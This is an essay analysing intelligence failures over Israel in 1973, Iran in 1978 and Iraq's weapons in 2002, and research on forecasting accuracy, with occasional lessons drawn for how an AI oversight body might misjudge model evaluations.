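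Davis (2003) shares this pessimism and, like Schmitt, puts readiness ahead of avoiding surprise. He wants governments to prepare defences that can succeed even when an attack is unexpected. Israel lacked such defences in 1973, and a proper plan for the regular troops would have helped despite all of Zeira's mistakes.

### Devil's advocates

The usual reply to Betts is that an organisation can at least make someone argue against the prevailing view. Eyal Pascovich, in a summary reproduced in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, describes the aim as encouraging doubt among both analysts and decision-makers. Even a devil's advocate who is wrong can be useful if he makes the others say what would change their minds.

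Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, set up a Review Department for this purpose. Since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to the director of military intelligence, so that managers can't block criticism of their work. The department was still operating in early 2023 and had begun to review working methods as well as assessments. Israelis still disagree about how much it improves the final product.

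The Americans considered using devil's advocates but dropped the idea. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, recounts that Colby's staff tried one out at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974 and wrote a formal proposal that November. Most of the managers they interviewed opposed the idea. Some said that a devil's advocate drifts into extreme positions and that everyone discounts him. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies themselves didn't believe. Colby's staff acknowledged in the proposal that the versions managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any effect.

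The objection about play-acting has less force for Israel in 1973, where at least six intelligence officers and the head of Mossad doubted the official assessment. They needed a way to reach Meir, and someone assigned to play the sceptic, with access to her, might have helped simply by passing on their arguments.

But the department's access doesn't guarantee that it will be believed. Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023, almost fifty years after the Review Department was created. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, blames flawed conceptions that elected and unelected officials had shared for more than a decade. Hanauer and Connell (2024) refer to suppressed dissent in their title, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. The failure counts against the department, although outsiders are much less likely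 to hear about errors it prevented.

A reviewer probably needs the power to gather new evidence as well as the right to object. In 1973 the most useful power would have been the ability to switch on the listening devices. Suppose an AI oversight body has concluded, after a long study, that open models trail closed ones by several months at hacking, and a new open model then matches the best closed one. The body's analysts may say that the test questions had leaked or that the run was lucky, and either explanation could be as reasonable as the one given in 1973, that Egypt was holding an exercise. The new result would be harder to dismiss if the body had agreed in advance which findings would count against its conclusion. Somebody who did not write the study should also see the raw results and be able to order new tests, even in a week when the evaluators are busy with another launch.

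## The CIA and the Iranian revolution

The Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, lost power slowly and in public, whereas Israel's analysts in 1973 had faced an enemy trying to deceive them. Protests against the Shah spread through 1978, he left the country in January 1979, and on 11 February Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric he had exiled in 1964, took over. CIA analysts did not conclude that the Shah might fall until early November 1978, ten months after the protests began.

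Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's analytic arm, asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had written about how governments misread each other, to find out why. Jervis worked with John Devlin, a senior analyst close to retirement. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) found that the analysts had passed on nearly all the news from Iran but had written no paper whose main subject was whether the protesters could overthrow the regime.

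The US government had very few analysts working on Iran. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, recalls his surprise that the CIA had only two political analysts and two economic analysts on the country. Neither the State Department's intelligence bureau nor the Pentagon's had an expert on Iranian politics. The CIA's senior political analyst knew the language and culture very well and had asked for years for more information about the clergy. His colleagues mostly deferred to him, so he rarely had to defend his assumptions. The political and economic analysts seldom discussed Iran in depth with each other, although inflation and a slowing economy were feeding the protests.

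### A year of short items

Much of the analysts' time went to the *National Intelligence Daily*, a classified bulletin for senior officials that looked and read like a newspaper. They also wrote for a weekly review read by regional specialists. Their output in 1978 went roughly like this:

- **January.** Police fired on a crowd in the holy city of Qom. Analysts reported that more people had died than the government admitted, and that religious dissidents would be more dangerous if they found allies.
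- **February.** The weekly review carried a good article on why the clergy opposed the Shah. Eight days later there were large riots in Tabriz, but nobody followed the article up.
- **April.** Analysts judged that riots and sabotage in many towns did not threaten the government's stability.
- **May and June.** They saw little room for compromise between the Shah and his religious opponents. The demonstrations planned for June passed off peacefully.
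- **July.** They published no political analysis of Iran at all.
- **August.** The Shah promised free elections, a cinema fire killed some 400 people, and many Iranians blamed the regime for it. Analysts described his new prime minister's task as reaching an accommodation with the clergy.
- **September.** The Shah imposed martial law, and troops killed some 300 protesters in Tehran. Analysts thought he had recovered his confidence.
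- **October.** Strikes cut oil production to a quarter of normal by the end of the month. The bulletin covered them one by one, without an explicit judgment on whether the regime could survive them.

Most of these items were accurate, and on the whole they were gloomier than the American embassy's reports. But they were too short for an analyst to weigh the evidence for and against a conclusion. One of the bulletin's longer articles, published on 14 September, covered the Shah's prospects in fifteen paragraphs of two or three sentences each, including three on his mood, four on the army's loyalty and five on the opposition. Items usually gave one explanation, with little sign of how the writer had reached it or what he had rejected.

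Editing could also remove the most important point. On 9 August an analyst ended a memorandum by suggesting that the next year might be a turning point in Iranian history, and compared the Shah to a man who had let the genie out of the bottle. The next day's bulletin printed a shortened version without those two sentences.

Each political item also had to be based on a new report, and analysts normally had to agree on the text with other agencies, so they tended to stop short of stating a conclusion. Several articles in mid-September implied that the Shah would fail to win over the moderate clergy. Someone reading them together could have worked this out, but officials received them one at a time.

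The daily flow of reports probably affected the analysts as well as their readers. Devlin and Jervis imagine an analyst who falls into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and wakes the following summer. He would be amazed at how strong the opposition had become and would probably question everything he had believed. His colleagues, who had read every report as it came in, compared each demonstration with the one a few weeks before, so they came to see more unrest as normal as the protests grew.

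Devlin and Jervis found that, until late summer, current reporting left the analysts enough time for longer work, and that few countries of similar importance had received as much of it. But the long papers were mostly descriptive and focused too far ahead. Analysts expected the Shah's real troubles to come in the mid-1980s, when oil production would decline and he would be preparing to hand over to his son. *Iran After the Shah* came out in August 1978 with a preface stating that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The paper had been finished in early summer, and apparently nobody asked whether it was still fit to issue.

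### The estimate that was never finished

A National Intelligence Estimate was the slow analysis that should have caught the problem. Work on it began in early 1978, only because several years had passed since the last one. It was still a draft throughout the summer, and in July the analysts published nothing on Iranian politics.

The drafting produced little argument. Devlin and Jervis describe sections by different authors that were more or less stapled together, with most of the effort going into wording. In the July draft, "all significant elements" of the power structure supported the Shah, "sometimes without great enthusiasm". By 6 September, "all" had become "most" and "sometimes" had become "often". Somebody had evidently become more worried, but only a reader with both drafts could have noticed. The September draft still described the chance of the riots getting out of control as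 relatively small, two days before the Shah declared martial law.

The State Department's intelligence bureau objected in a footnote on 11 September, doubting that the Shah could suppress urban violence without substantial force. The next day it asked for a quicker paper on his immediate prospects. The CIA took a week to agree, and the State Department took another ten days to write the paper. By then the streets were quiet, and the drafters concluded that the Shah no longer seemed in immediate danger, though they questioned whether he could last another 18 to 24 months. Officials dropped this paper too, because they thought it focused too much on the near term, and asked for a new estimate covering both the near and the long term. A draft was ready at the end of October. By 6 November, when the Shah appointed a military government, events had made it useless.

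Fast and slow analysis both failed in this case. The daily items kept up with events but did not address the main question. The analysts working on the estimate had months to examine that question, but they started by assuming that the Shah was secure. A paper written in two or three weeks might have suited the crisis best, but when the agencies finally wrote one, a temporary lull influenced its conclusion. The CIA could once produce special estimates in a few days or a week, and one of the two authors thought that losing this ability had contributed to the failure. He also missed the old rivalry between the current and estimates offices, which had at least forced people to examine their assumptions. This is an argument for keeping the two offices separate, as the CIA did until 1973.

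### The crackdown that never came

The analysts were confident largely because they believed the Shah would use overwhelming force if the unrest became serious. This was reasonable, since he had crushed protests in 1963, his army was loyal, and most journalists and diplomats expected him to do it again.

But it was very hard to test. If the Shah held back during a week of riots, he might have been willing to use massive force but thought the riots too small to need it, or he might have lost the will to use it. His restraint fit both explanations equally well. Anyone could tell them apart only if unrest grew so large that a determined ruler would certainly have acted, and by then it might be too late to save him. The analysts made this worse by reasoning that, since he had not cracked down, the situation couldn't be that serious.

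They also expected the opposition to split, with the moderate clergy making a deal and isolating Khomeini. This belief had the same weakness, because a united opposition might still split later. The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile, since repression would probably unite the opposition, and while the Shah waited for a split, the protests he might have to repress kept growing. In mid-August the embassy warned that the moderates did not feel able to oppose Khomeini openly, but the CIA's published analysis never included this warning.

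Embassy cables showed that Washington was urging the Shah to keep liberalising and to use as little force as possible, which was evidence against a crackdown. But CIA analysts were not supposed to comment on American policy, and when Jervis asked them how this advice fitted with their prediction, they were startled and said they hadn't noticed the conflict. The daily format also hid the problem, because analysts would have reported a crackdown but would not write an item to say that one had again failed to happen.

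Devlin and Jervis wanted analysts to write down sharper predictions, even if only for themselves. In December 1977 the embassy had no doubt that the authorities would restore order by force if student protests continued. It wrote much the same in August 1978, when the protests were far larger, and nobody seems to have compared the two statements. If analysts had recorded how much disorder they thought the Shah would tolerate, they would have seen that he tolerated far more. Devlin and Jervis thought one failed prediction should have made analysts re-examine the belief behind it, though not persuaded them that he was about to fall.

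An AI oversight body could easily hold a belief of this kind, such as that a developer would delay any model it found really dangerous. It would then take each on-schedule release as evidence that the model was safe, when the release might equally show that the developer was willing to release a dangerous model.

### Officials who didn't want to know

The House Intelligence Committee's *Iran* (1979), an eight-page staff report, came out several months before Devlin and Jervis reached their conclusions, and it spread the blame more widely than they did. According to UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979), the subcommittee responsible for the report found that the administration was so settled in its view of the Shah that it had little interest in news of his opponents. One analyst had told the staff, "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran."

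The staff also compared the CIA's bulletin with the State Department's daily, the *Morning Summary*. The House Intelligence Committee noted that by the end of January 1978, State's analysts had reported that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, and they covered the unrest steadily through the spring. The CIA's coverage was patchier and somewhat less gloomy. Because both publications were dailies, this difference suggests that the daily format doesn't fully explain the CIA's weaker coverage. But State's analysts did not predict the Shah's fall, and in September they reported that he seemed to have recovered his self-confidence.

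Jervis largely agrees about the lack of interest. Officials paid little attention to intelligence on Iran until early autumn, and even then they were occupied with the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, adds that diplomats sent some of their most informative reports as airgrams, low-priority messages that rarely reached senior people. But the CIA had also not written a paper on the Shah's survival. Its analysts might have done so if officials had asked, so the two groups probably share the blame for its absence.

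CIA officers who commented on the post-mortem thought it neglected the political context and should have criticised the embassy and the CIA station more for failing to collect information. Jervis partly concedes both points. Bowie had told him to concentrate on what analysts did with the information they had, and Jervis had cut several pages on American policy because he expected a leak and didn't want to help the administration's critics. Another officer reportedly said it was no wonder Jervis had found misperception, since he was an expert on it. That objection has some force, but no theory of perception is needed to see that the paper on the regime's survival was missing.

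### How much depth could have changed

Devlin and Jervis thought better methods would have raised the CIA's odds of recognising extreme danger sooner, but that it was unlikely to have done so much before September, whatever its methods. They were not surprised that it took until November. They recommended giving up some daily coverage to make room for deeper analysis, and had the impression that "no one would have greatly suffered" from fewer bulletin items on Iran.

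They also doubted that spare time alone would have produced the right papers. Someone would have had to choose the questions, and the analysts were too close to daily events to do this by themselves. The analysts mostly wrote summaries, so they had little practice in weighing rival explanations. They had few colleagues to criticise their drafts and hardly any contact with outside experts during the crisis. The senior intelligence officer responsible for the region became pessimistic in October, partly because he had heard a State Department official call the Shah a coward who had run away in 1953. He lost faith in the political analysts' judgment and did not debate the matter with them.

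The analysts also lacked information. Almost no American official in Iran spoke good Farsi, and nobody interviewed ordinary demonstrators. Khomeini's speeches circulated freely on cassette, and the senior analyst had told the CIA station where in the Tehran bazaar to look for them, but the analysts received only one. More time for analysis would not have revealed what the crowds wanted. But a serious study begun in the spring might have shown how little anyone knew about Khomeini's following and given the analysts a stronger case for finding out more.

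It is also hard to learn much from the people who were right. Most of them had thought the Shah weak for years, and some had probably predicted his fall before. The CIA had contributed to estimates in the late 1950s and early 1960s that gave him little chance of surviving, and his later success made analysts wary of repeating the mistake. Devlin and Jervis admitted that they could not tell which faults had caused the failure without comparing it with successes and false alarms.

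Thirty years later, Jervis thought that better analysis would have made the CIA less certain about the Shah but would not have led it to a fundamentally different conclusion. Less certainty would still have been useful to an official who was urging the Shah to liberalise and assumed that the Shah could always fall back on the army. Jervis regretted that US officials had not discussed the danger frankly in the spring and summer, when they had more options, but he doubted that any of those options would have saved the regime.

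## The Iraq weapons estimate of 2002 and its inquiries

The American agencies worked on their Iran estimate for most of 1978 and never finished it. In the autumn of 2002 they finished one on Iraq, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, in about three weeks, and almost all of its main judgments were wrong. They concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make more, was producing chemical weapons again, and could have a nuclear bomb by the end of the decade. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks in 1991 and had not tried to revive the nuclear programme. The agencies were right that Iraq's missiles could fly further than the United Nations allowed, but they overestimated how far.

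Two inquiries examined the agencies' daily pace as well as their mistakes. The Kerr Group, four former senior intelligence officers including former CIA deputy director Richard Kerr, presented its unclassified report in July 2004. The WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush and led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman, reported in March 2005. Both thought the pace had done harm, but neither considered it the main cause of the failure.

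### Three weeks in September

Senator Richard Durbin of the Senate intelligence committee asked on 9 September for the estimate to be produced within three weeks. Agencies usually take several months, including at least one to review a finished draft. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* attributes part of the rush to a mishandled earlier request. The committee's chairman had asked in July for an estimate that would have covered Iraq's weapons, but the CIA's congressional office didn't pass this on to the officers responsible for the subject. One of them said he could have started in July, which would have given the agencies about ten weeks.

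Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, describe how three people drafted separate sections of the estimate, largely by compiling judgments that the agencies had already published. The agencies then argued over the text in one long meeting instead of the usual several rounds. A joint committee of nuclear specialists tried several times to meet about the main technical dispute but never did.

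That dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, although they matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department's experts disagreed, but they thought Iraq's other purchases showed that it had restarted its nuclear programme. The CIA based the same conclusion on the tubes and would not have reached it without them. The estimate could therefore present the conclusion as the view of "most agencies". A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of the other purchases would have had no good reason to think the programme had restarted.

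The WMD Commission thought a meeting of the nuclear specialists might at least have clarified this dispute. But the officers and analysts who worked on the estimate said the deadline probably hadn't changed its overall judgments, and the commissioners agreed. I find this believable, since the officers and analysts could have used the deadline as an excuse and didn't.

### Old judgments under new ones

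The drafters had little time to re-examine earlier work, and much of it was weaker than it looked. The commissioners described a problem they called "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another and leave out the doubts about the first.

In the 2002 estimate, analysts put Iraq's chemical weapons stock at 100 to 500 metric tons, mostly because Iraq had not accounted for all its old weapons and could make more. They then saw trucks at ammunition depots in satellite pictures and judged that the trucks were moving chemical munitions. They concluded from this that Iraq had added much of the stock in the past year. After the war, the agency that analyses satellite pictures decided that the trucks had probably been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

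Even the increase in activity may not have been real. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown. Some of the "new" activity may have been going on earlier without being photographed. An AI oversight body could make the same mistake if it doubled its testing and then reported that dangerous results were becoming more common.

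Doubtful judgments also spread from one subject to another. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Then reports arrived of mobile biological weapons plants, based almost entirely on information that one man, code-named Curveball, had made up. The analysts reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too, and they became more confident again that it had a chemical programme.

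### One source, many reports

Officials had read about Iraq's weapons many times before they saw the estimate. The commissioners examined a selection of articles from the President's Daily Brief and found the same faults as in the estimate, but worse. The articles were too short to explain doubts, and some headlines were more alarming than the text. Writers sometimes attributed a claim to several sources when it relied very heavily on one.

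The commissioners also thought that a steady run of articles on one topic gave readers a false sense of confirmation. For example, a minister might start with even odds that the mobile plants exist, and consider a spy's report three times as likely if they do. One report raises the odds to three to one, or 75 per cent. Four independent reports would raise them to 81 to one, or about 99 per cent. But if all four come from Curveball, the minister should stay close to 75 per cent, and well below it if anyone has doubts about him.

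Readers often couldn't make that correction because the CIA's reports didn't normally show whether a series came from one person or several. Kerr and colleagues also found that the agency often described the same source in different ways. Senior officials' questions added to the repetition, because briefers usually sent out the answers in the same format. One official's questions could lead to several more articles and make the topic look more important to everyone else.

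Allied intelligence services also passed each other reports without naming the sources, so they could appear to agree independently when they had all relied on the same person. AI institutes in different countries could also appear to agree independently if each repeated a developer's own test results.

The commissioners saw only some of the articles, and they couldn't measure how certain any reader had become. They found that the brief "likely" conveyed too much certainty, which seems fair.

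### Quick answers without a whole picture

In the months before the war, officials sent the agencies a stream of questions about Iraq, and analysts answered quickly and confidently. Kerr and colleagues thought that these answers made the agencies appear to know more than they did. Analysts wrote detailed pieces on many separate subjects, but nobody combined them into an account of how Iraq worked as a country. They might have noticed how much information was missing if they had tried to write one.

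It might also have combined two familiar lines of work. In 1993 the agencies had called United Nations sanctions "Saddam's Achilles' heel" because they were ruining Iraq's economy. The weapons analysts knew that the sanctions would not end until Iraq disarmed. Neither group seriously asked whether Saddam had given up the weapons to end the sanctions, while pretending to keep them so that Iran would stay afraid of him. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that this was roughly what had happened. The commissioners doubted that combining the work would have led analysts to the right answer, because the specialists on Iraqi politics also assumed that he would never disarm.

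Kerr and colleagues partly blamed how the agencies had organised themselves since the Cold War. Whenever a crisis came, managers set up a task force or a single-issue centre and staffed it with experts from the regional offices, who seldom went back. The weapons work ended up with technical specialists, and colleagues who knew the country didn't review it. House committee staff praised such centres in 1996, but they were looking at the help the centres gave to operations, so both views could be right. An AI body that forms a special team for every major launch could weaken its permanent research groups in the same way, unless it sets a date for people to return.

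Kerr and colleagues judged analysts' prewar work on what would happen in Iraq after Saddam particularly insightful and largely accurate, but found that it had little or no effect on policy. This work included assessments of how Iraq's ethnic and tribal factions would react. The analysts had little secret information on these questions and relied on regional expertise built up over years.

They attributed the difference to what officials thought the agencies were good at. Officials deferred to the agencies on weapons, where secret information and technical analysis seemed to give them special knowledge, but apparently paid little attention to them on Iraqi society. So the agencies had the most influence on weapons, where they were wrong, and their good analysis of Iraqi society, which drew on long expertise, didn't help anyone make a decision.

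The praise should be treated with some caution, because the Kerr Group were intelligence veterans under contract to the CIA's director, and their unclassified report doesn't list the individual forecasts for others to check. Foreseeing trouble between Iraq's factions may also have been easier than discovering that a secretive ruler had destroyed his weapons. Even so, the finding counts against the view that deeper analysis will improve decisions by itself.

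### Would more time have helped?

The best evidence that the pace did harm comes from the analysts. In the *Analysis* chapter of the WMD Commission's report, one explained that an office that wrote nothing for the President's Daily Brief had nothing to show for its work. An Iraq analyst faced so many requests for current reporting that he gave up long-term research and then stopped reading his own incoming intelligence. He had a junior colleague who knew nothing about Iraqi weapons pick out reports that might interest him.

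The commissioners called this case unusually dramatic, but ordinary analysts were also short of time. A 1994 study had found that analysts spent two hours each day scanning 200 to 300 documents just to find something worth writing about, or 24 to 36 seconds per document. An analyst working at that speed would have trouble noticing that two reports probably came from the same person.

But in its covering letter to the president, the WMD Commission put the main blame on poor collection, serious errors in analysing the information that did arrive, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption. After 1998 the CIA had no sources of its own in Iraq dedicated to reporting on these weapons, and more thinking time in Washington would not have supplied any. Saddam had told so few people about his decision to disarm that his own generals were surprised to learn in late 2002 that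 Iraq had no such weapons.

The agencies had also held their assumptions for too long for a busy autumn to explain them. In twelve years, they produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. A senior officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise in arguing the other side. Current reporting may have taken up much of that time, but even a very busy office could have written one paper if its managers had wanted it.

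More time would also not have corrected how analysts treated contrary evidence. They dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. When several human sources told them that Iraq had no banned weapons, many officers suspected deception. They had some reason for suspicion, because Iraq had deceived them before the 1991 Gulf War about a nuclear programme that turned out to be far more advanced than they had thought. But they came to treat both confirming and contradicting evidence as support for the same theory.

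Another Iraq question also counts against the pace as the main cause. Officials kept pressing analysts for links between Saddam and al-Qaeda. The analysts searched repeatedly but held to their judgment that the two had no operational relationship. They were under the same pressure in the same months, but they hadn't started with a firm belief that such a relationship existed.

Kerr and colleagues thought that analysts would have been unlikely to change their minds about the weapons even if they had re-examined their assumptions. This seems right about the basic conclusion, but I think the pace mainly made everyone overconfident, because analysts kept repeating qualified judgments until others treated them as facts. A slower, more careful estimate would probably still have said that Iraq had banned weapons, but it might have shown Congress how little evidence there was. The 2002 estimate did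 include one such warning on page 13, that analysts knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, but it had already stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

Long experience on one subject may have helped some analysts. Three agencies dissented from parts of the estimate, and the commissioners thought the dissents were at least somewhat closer to the truth. One of the three was the State Department's intelligence bureau, where people tended to stay on one subject. The commissioners also warned that people who do this for years can rely too much on their past judgments.

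### A research unit behind a wall

The commissioners still wanted to protect long-term research. In Recommendation 6 of their chapter on analysis, they proposed a new unit under the National Intelligence Council, the body that oversees the estimates. The unit would "wall off" its analysts from daily demands. These analysts would lead in-depth studies involving several agencies, examine neglected long-term threats, and argue against prevailing views.

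Some of the staff would be permanent, but at least half, and perhaps most, would be on loan from the agencies. A loan would typically last two years, although someone could come just long enough to finish one urgent study. The commissioners chose the council because it already focused on long-term questions, regularly consulted outside experts, and had a reputation for treating the agencies equally.

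The WMD Commission expected critics to say that the unit would separate researchers from the people following events. Researchers might then drift into questions that interested them but didn't matter to decision-makers. This worry had a precedent. Treverton and Hutchings (2019), in *An invisible agency produces security intelligence*, recall that the old Board of National Estimates was replaced because it seemed too detached and academic. Both men later chaired the council that succeeded it.

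The commissioners replied that the loans would prevent this. Analysts would arrive knowing which questions were current and would leave before they lost touch. While they were in the unit, a shared computer network would let them draw on colleagues still doing daily work. Afterwards they would take deeper knowledge of their subject back to their old offices and improve the quick reports too.

This answers the worry about isolation well, but two years isn't long to become an expert. If a unit of 20 people had ten on two-year loans, five would leave every year, and their replacements would need time to settle in. The home offices would also lose some of their best people, which was the Kerr Group's complaint about task forces too. The fixed term makes that loss less serious, provided people do go back.

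### What became of it

The White House (2005) called the aim of the recommendation sound but wanted officials to explore alternatives, including long-term research teams inside the agencies' own analytic offices. The council did get a unit, the Long Range Analysis Unit, which its first director set up in 2005, according to the Stimson Center's biography of him, *Mathew Burrows*. In July 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, reported that the unit had finished a study of democratisation around the world and had several more under way. The staff of the President's Daily Brief had also formed a team to make sure the brief covered long-term subjects.

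These changes did little to weaken the influence of the daily brief elsewhere. The Brookings study *Getting Analysis Right* (Lieberthal, 2009) drew on interviews with current and former officials from across the agencies and their customers. President Bush had sometimes spent an hour a day on the brief, and CIA analysts earned rewards for items he found interesting. Lieberthal found that this affected which topics they chose and how they wrote about them. Some used more dramatic language to get an item accepted, or held back useful information from other officials until the president had seen it. Subjects that didn't interest the president, such as climate change, received little attention.

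Bush cared about the daily brief but also made time for longer discussions. By September 2008, analysts had given him almost 100 "deep dives", or extended briefings on one issue, and these sometimes led to immediate decisions. But Lieberthal thought the emphasis on the brief had drawn the agencies away from deeper research overall. He also found fault with the slower estimates, because they often arrived too late and ran to 90 pages or more, and senior officials put them in a safe and never read them.

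His interviewees agreed with each other to a surprising degree, but they were anonymous, and he does not say how much research went undone. He had also been a senior White House official, so his account may reflect what officials at that level wanted from the agencies.

Figures for the following years are more encouraging. Kojm (2015), in *Change and Continuity*, reports that the National Intelligence Council tripled its output for senior policy meetings between 2010 and 2014, mostly in short papers. The number of National Intelligence Estimates also rose and stayed about 50 per cent above the 2010 level, although the council's staff shrank by 6 per cent. Kojm credits a reorganisation in which other managers took over time-consuming tasks such as overseeing collection, so the council's senior officers could concentrate on analysis. Agency analysts, especially at the CIA, also did more of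 the drafting.

Kojm chaired the council in those years and was describing his own record. He had also limited the main text of an estimate to 20 pages, after the average length had reached 68 in 2009, so later estimates may have taken less work. CIA analysts may also have done less research for their own agency if they drafted more for the council. Still, his account is fairly good evidence that an organisation can produce many more quick papers without giving up its long ones, at least if it relieves the writers of other duties.

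The Long Range Analysis Unit later became the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job by 2025 was to produce *Global Trends*, a report on the long-term future published every four years. This was long-range work, but the commissioners had in mind a place where analysts could study a difficult subject in depth and then take what they had learned back to their daily jobs.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the group as part of wider cuts. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that her office would shrink to about 1,300 people from nearly 2,000 in February. In a fact sheet, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda, and said its draft of the next *Global Trends* violated professional standards. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old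 precedent* reports that former officials instead attributed the closure to the draft's warnings about climate change, which they said interfered with the administration's support for fossil fuels. The commissioners had designed the group to keep its analysts free from daily requests, but this did not protect it from a director who rejected its work.

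## Research on speed, updating and accuracy of judgment

Devlin and Jervis had no successes or false alarms to compare with the failure over Iran. Psychologists and medical researchers can collect hundreds or thousands of judgments and score the good and bad ones in the same way. The forecasting studies mostly measure how often people revise their forecasts and how far ahead they forecast, while the medical studies measure what changes when reviewers take shortcuts.

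### Small steps and large jumps

The best data on how people revise judgments come from a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 and sponsored by IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to answer questions about world politics with probabilities.

The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, they took the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, subtracted it from 1, squared the result and doubled it. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5. They calculated a score for each day, using the forecaster's most recent forecast, and averaged the daily scores.

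Suppose two people forecast whether any open-weight model will pass a certain hacking test within 100 days, and one does on the last day. Both forecasters start at 40 per cent. The first raises her forecast by ten percentage points every 20 days as evidence comes in, reaching 80 per cent for the last 20 days. Her scores for the five periods are 0.72, 0.50, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.08, which average 0.36. The second waits 80 days and then jumps to 95 per cent. His final forecast is more accurate than hers, but his average score is worse, at 0.58, because he scored 0.72 for each of the first four periods.

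If no model passes, each small revision moves her forecast further from the truth, and her score averages 0.76. Somebody who ignored the same evidence and stayed at 40 per cent would do better, scoring 0.32. Frequent revision therefore helps only if the evidence is reliable.

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasting tournament participants who worked alone on 481 questions, half of which stayed open for 81 days or less. The average forecaster made an initial forecast on each question and revised it once, and revisions averaged 20 percentage points. The researchers sorted people by how often and how far they revised, then scored their accuracy on a separate set of questions, where lower scores are better. Those who made small, frequent revisions were more accurate, averaging 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, rare ones.

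The data don't support telling analysts to revise their forecasts in small steps. People who made small revisions did better mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with every revision 30 per cent smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4 per cent. About two-thirds of the forecasters would have been more accurate with larger revisions.

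Frequent revisers' first forecasts were no more accurate than other people's, but their last ones were more accurate. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics, so some of their advantage may have come from knowledge rather than from revising often. Still, accuracy seems to have come from a well-founded starting judgment and regular attention afterwards, and the most accurate group was good at both. This is close to the division between strategic analysis and current reporting.

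Checking a forecast without changing it didn't help. People who often re-entered the same number scored slightly worse than those who rarely did (about 0.37 against 0.35, where lower is better). Arye Shalev likewise reassessed the Israeli conception without changing it.

More revision probably has diminishing returns. The top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom the organisers called "superforecasters", made about five forecasts per question, and among them the link between frequency and accuracy was much weaker. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply where information arrives in a few large steps, as in drug trials. Information about AI can arrive this way when models launch, so an evaluator used to adjusting an estimate by two or three points could be much too slow when a new model doubles the best score on a hacking test.

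### Training, teams and time to think

The Good Judgment Project assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training, which taught them to combine conflicting sources and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before. Atanasov and colleagues report that the training improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 10 per cent in each of the four forecasting seasons. That is a large gain from an hour of training, but AI evaluators will often struggle to find a base rate for something no model has done before.

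Working in teams helped about as much. Teams did about 10 per cent better than people working alone in a part of the tournament with 199 questions, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarises a 2021 paper by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, which attributes most such gains to less noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Teams also brought in extra information on short-term questions and reduced bias on long-term ones. An oversight body's director who assigns one person to judge each model in launch week loses some of that benefit.

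*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also reports that forecasters who deliberated longer were more accurate. This is the tournament finding most relevant to speed, but it is weak evidence about the effect of deadlines. The organisers controlled who got training and who joined a team, but they let people decide how long to think. Keen forecasters may think for longer and also be more accurate for other reasons. An experiment on time pressure would need to give comparable experts the same problem and assign their deadlines at random.

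### How accurate working analysts are

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined forecasts that professional analysts had made as part of their jobs, whereas tournament volunteers answer questions that others have carefully written to be scorable. The 1,514 forecasts came from reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the reports gave probabilities as numbers, such as one in ten. Two outside experts determined what had happened.

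The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. That figure can't be compared with the tournament's because this version of the score runs from 0 to 1 and the questions were different. A fairer comparison is 0.240, the score someone would have received by knowing how often the forecast events happened overall and giving every event that probability.

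These results are some of the best evidence against Schmitt's doubts about long-range estimates. Mandel and Barnes compared forecasts covering less than six months with those covering six months to about a year, and found no significant difference in accuracy or confidence. But a year is short for strategic analysis. They also didn't measure how long the analysts had worked on each forecast, so the result doesn't show whether spending more time on a forecast makes it more accurate.

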